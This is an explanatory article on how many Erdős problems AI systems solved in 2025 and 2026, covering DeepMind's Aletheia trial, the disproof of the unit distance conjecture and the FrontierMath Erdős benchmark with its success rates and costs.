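The number of AI solutions in 2025 could be zero, two or about twenty, depending on what counts as a solution. In early January 2026, the community wiki listed no complete, autonomous AI solutions from 2025 without an earlier published counterpart. It listed a few rediscoveries, two complete solutions by people and AI together, and about 16 published solutions that AI tools had found by searching, including finds from October.

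By the summer of 2026 the numbers were much larger. The wiki is no longer updated, and its last data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, counted the problems in each category.

| Category in the wiki | Problems | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | No significant human contribution; no comparable published work found |
| AI alone, literature found afterwards | 24 | Comparable published work turned up later |
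| AI building on known literature | 37 | Comparable published work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human contribution |
| Literature search | 77 | AI-assisted search for earlier or related work |
| Formalisation | 184 | A statement or proof put into a formal language |
| Rewriting | 9 | Help with explaining a proof |
| Computation | 3 | Help with calculations |

These figures can't be added up, because some problems, such as #1026, belong to more than one category. The figure of 57 is also not the number of problems that AI solved by itself. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the entries include partial results, and that some are unverified or even incorrect. The first two rows give an idea of how often an apparently new proof turns out not to be new. They cover at most 81 problems, and for 24 of those, or about 30%, somebody later found comparable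 published work. The true share may be higher, since people may find more old papers.

Tao warned against comparing the raw totals, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and an entry can change category when someone finds an old paper. People also tend to report successes more than failures, so the totals don't show how many problems people tried the tools on. In his own summary, Tao sorted the contributions by the role AI had played, whereas a raw total counts them all equally. In some, AI supplied crucial calculations or key steps of a moderately complicated new proof. In others, mathematicians wrote difficult research papers by mostly traditional means and used AI only for secondary tasks such as code, references or pictures.

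A single idea can also be counted as several solutions. AI systems solved #729 on 10 January 2026 and #401 the next day. Contributors soon noticed that small changes to the argument for #728 solve both. Sothanaphan later derived all three results from one theorem.

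## How often does AI succeed, and can it solve the hard problems?

One large trial in 2025 recorded failed attempts, which counts of solved problems leave out. From 2 to 9 December, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent based on the Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 Erdős problems that the website then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and includes a verifier that checks them. On Terence Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues reported the failures prominently in their account of the trial.

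### From 700 problems to 13 answers

The verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians marked 200 of these right or wrong and left 12 undecided, some because the question was open-ended. They found 137 of the 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, which left 13 correct answers to the intended question.

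Nine of the 13 were not new. For five problems (#333, #591, #705, #992 and #1105), Aletheia found a solution already in print. For #397, #659, #935 and #1089, it wrote correct proofs, but the team later found older solutions. The new results were complete solutions to #652 and #1051 and an answer to one part each of #654 and #1040. Feng and colleagues originally counted #935 as a new partial solution, which is why some accounts give five new results and eight known ones. They had at one point believed that nine were new. Every later reduction came from checking the literature rather than from a mathematical mistake.

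Aletheia gave a correct answer, old or new, to 13 of 700 problems, or 1.9%. Those 13 were 6.5% of the 200 answers that its verifier had passed, which measures how far one could trust the system's own checking. It produced complete new solutions to 2 of the 700 problems, or about 0.3%.

These rates are rough. The verifier passed no answers to 488 of the problems, and nobody graded those answers. The first graders were mostly not experts in the relevant fields and worked quickly to narrow down the rest, so they may have rejected some correct proofs. Some failures also happened because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Thomas Bloom's site, and it often used a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term. But the number of new solutions may fall if more of them turn up in old papers.

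Mathematicians sometimes disagreed even about whether a proof was correct. Four of the five who graded Aletheia's original proof of #1051 accepted it, but the fifth objected that the proof justified an important step only by citing "standard comparison theorems". They debated the point and never agreed, so the team published a proof from another run.

### Obscurity and "subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult. They judge that none of the four new results would justify a research paper by itself, and that some are comparable to student exercises. Problem #652, about how few different distances a point in the plane can have to the other points in a set, followed immediately from published theorems. They make a tentative exception for #1051, a question about when the sum of an infinite series is irrational.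 Related papers existed, but none settled it, and Aletheia's argument did not seem to copy any of them. Mathematicians later generalised it, with Aletheia's help, in a separate research paper.

This conclusion covers only the problems that Aletheia solved. The 700 problems also included some that specialists had worked on for decades, and Aletheia solved none of those.

The four rediscoveries may be cases of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without credit. The training data need not have included the original paper, since a later source could have contained the argument. The rediscoveries may also be innocent, because two people can easily find a simple enough proof independently, and neither may think it worth announcing. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that mathematicians had long ago found even the solutions that still appear new,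 and never published them.

### #1196 and the unit distance problem

Some of the results that followed in 2026 are hard to explain by the obscurity of the problems. Problem #1196, which Erdős posed with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, concerns the possible size of primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, the enthusiasts who had worked on #333, also worked on this problem. According to Quanta Magazine, Price would ask a chatbot for a solution, have a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeat this until an answer looked workable. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself, so Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could. The two published the solution in May 2026 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others.

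The method was useful beyond #1196. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, reports machine-checked proofs for #1196 and two other Erdős problems, #164 and #1217. It notes that one method resolves several conjectures at once.

The unit distance problem, #90, was far better known. It concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a suitably scaled square grid give slightly more than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured in 1946, and most mathematicians believed, that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is less than n to that power once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed exponent above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points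 with more than n to that power pairs.

The model's construction came from algebraic number theory, which studies number fields, the systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. It used a Golod–Shafarevich-type argument, which number theorists normally use to show that certain towers of ever larger number fields never end. Nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a streamlined version. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

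Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France, was one of the nine. He wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended it without hesitation. "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that," he added. Adamczewski and Bloom, in their paper on FrontierMath Erdős, call the solutions of #90, #146 and #183 "a watershed moment". All three problems were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers. Bloom's opinion carries particular weight because he had complained about OpenAI's claims in October 2025 and had criticised his own list as a measure of AI.

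### Why announcements are weak evidence of a success rate

The disproof of #90 showed that an AI model could solve a hard problem, but not how often one would. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) objected that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaints into four. First, people announce successes but not failures. Second, they often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost. Third, it is unclear how much human mathematicians guided the model. Fourth, it is unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

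The last of these objections applies to unpublished work as well as old papers. In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, including three of Erdős's, with Lean proofs for all ten. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Surveys of published papers are also biased towards success. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found eight numbered Erdős problems, including #90 and #1196, among the fully resolved problems in its sample of AI-assisted papers, but cautions that the sample is not a definitive count.

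Tao gave the First Proof project as an example of better evidence. Mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online. In the second round, four AI systems tried ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one answer on seven of them. The cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This success rate is far above any rate for open Erdős problems, but the contributors had already solved these problems with short proofs, so all were known to be within reach of existing mathematics.

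### Tests on fixed sets of problems

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems" for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent searched for Lean proofs of 353 statements that volunteers and others had already written in Lean. Some were only parts or variants of a problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine resolved statements belong to seven problems, and the agent clearly settled only four of them (#26, #125, #152 and #846). The website also marks #741 as solved, although whether it is depends on the meaning of "density". The agent settled two of the three parts of #12 and only a variant of #138, so both remain open. It resolved 2.5% of the statements, but calculating a rate for whole problems would require knowing how many problems the 353 statements covered.

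*FrontierMath Erdős* tested harder problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems, including only those for which a human solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help or internet access, but it could use computer algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

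A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems (#74 and #126). The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Astra also disproved #1 in the same run, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices, which was over the limit. The testers had metered its spending at a cheaper model's rates because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices.

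At a success rate of 3% and $300 per attempt, one solution costs about $10,000 on average. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, varying the set-up and often allowing larger budgets. These brought the total to five conjectures solved, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

| Problem | What GPT-6 Astra established | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
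| #1 | Disproof of a conjecture about sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproof of a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proof that sums of pairs from a large set have many different prime factors | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proof that a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
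| #571 | Proof that every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs for some forbidden graph | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved #74 and #126 in every attempt, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures. This suggests that it could reliably solve a few problems and that most were well beyond it, at least at these budgets, so its 3% score does not mean it had a 3% chance on each problem.

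### What Astra solved

Erdős posed #1 in 1931, at the age of 18, and later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 have this property, but other sets with it can have a smaller largest element. For example, {3, 5, 6, 7} only goes up to 7, while {1, 2, 4, 8} goes up to 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest element in a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power n. The best constructions had brought the fraction down to about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. It built a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero and turned them into sets. The proof doesn't give the size of set needed for any particular fraction, though Bloom thinks a little more work could supply this.

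For #74, Erdős and two co-authors considered infinite graphs in which one can remove all odd cycles from any n vertices by deleting a small number of edges. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with n. Astra showed that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours suffice. Its argument removes odd cycles in stages until two colours are enough, then restores the deleted edges in stages, tightly controlling where it uses the third colour.

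Problem #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is about trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. It holds that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k vertices. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and one published collection called it "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory". Astra's proof is short. It counts the ways to order the vertices and then choose a later vertex that is joined to the first. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m × (n − 1)! ways. By induction, this number is at most (k − 2) × n!, plus the number of cases in which the vertices from the first to the chosen one contain a copy of the tree rooted at the first vertex. If the graph has no copy of the tree, there are no such cases, so 2m × (n − 1)! is at most (k − 2) × n!. Therefore m is at most (k − 2)n/2, as the conjecture requires.

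Bloom had warned that some of the 68 problems might have surprisingly simple solutions, and #548 did. That problem is famous, so a lack of attempts can't explain why it stayed open. Bloom considers the solution to #571 the most difficult of the five, and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to the substantial earlier research on the problem.

### How far the benchmark answers Tao

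*FrontierMath Erdős* meets three of Tao's objections. Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance and the results cover all of them, the budget is public, and nobody guides the model. It also compares models on the same problems, which announcements rarely do. The further attempts are weaker evidence because their budgets and set-ups varied, although Adamczewski and Bloom report the failures and costs for these too.

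Contamination is harder to rule out. No solution to any of the 68 was known in August 2026, so a model whose training ended earlier could not have memorised one. It might still have combined published ideas with little new added, and only experts can judge whether it did. The test may also underestimate the models. A model can find a correct proof but fail to put it into Lean, and a solution like that of #90, which took 1.2 million lines, is unlikely to fit within a $300 budget.

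### October to December 2026

The benchmark's results were soon out of date. According to the benchmark page maintained by Adamczewski and Bloom's project, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, including the five from Epoch AI's own attempts. Many of the other solutions came from 722 manuscripts by an internal OpenAI model, which the company published on 6 October. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists among these manuscripts a proof that five colours are not enough for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem (#508), which leaves 6 or 7 as the answer. Another manuscript proves Erdős's conjecture that a set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain arbitrarily long sequences of evenly spaced numbers (#3).

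This time OpenAI disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so the success rate was about 9% if each group represents one solved problem. That rate isn't comparable with the scores on Bloom's list, because OpenAI chose which problems to attempt and they came from all over mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also reports that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Some of the manuscripts had errors, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised fourteen.

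By December 2026, AI mathematics had moved well beyond Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean.
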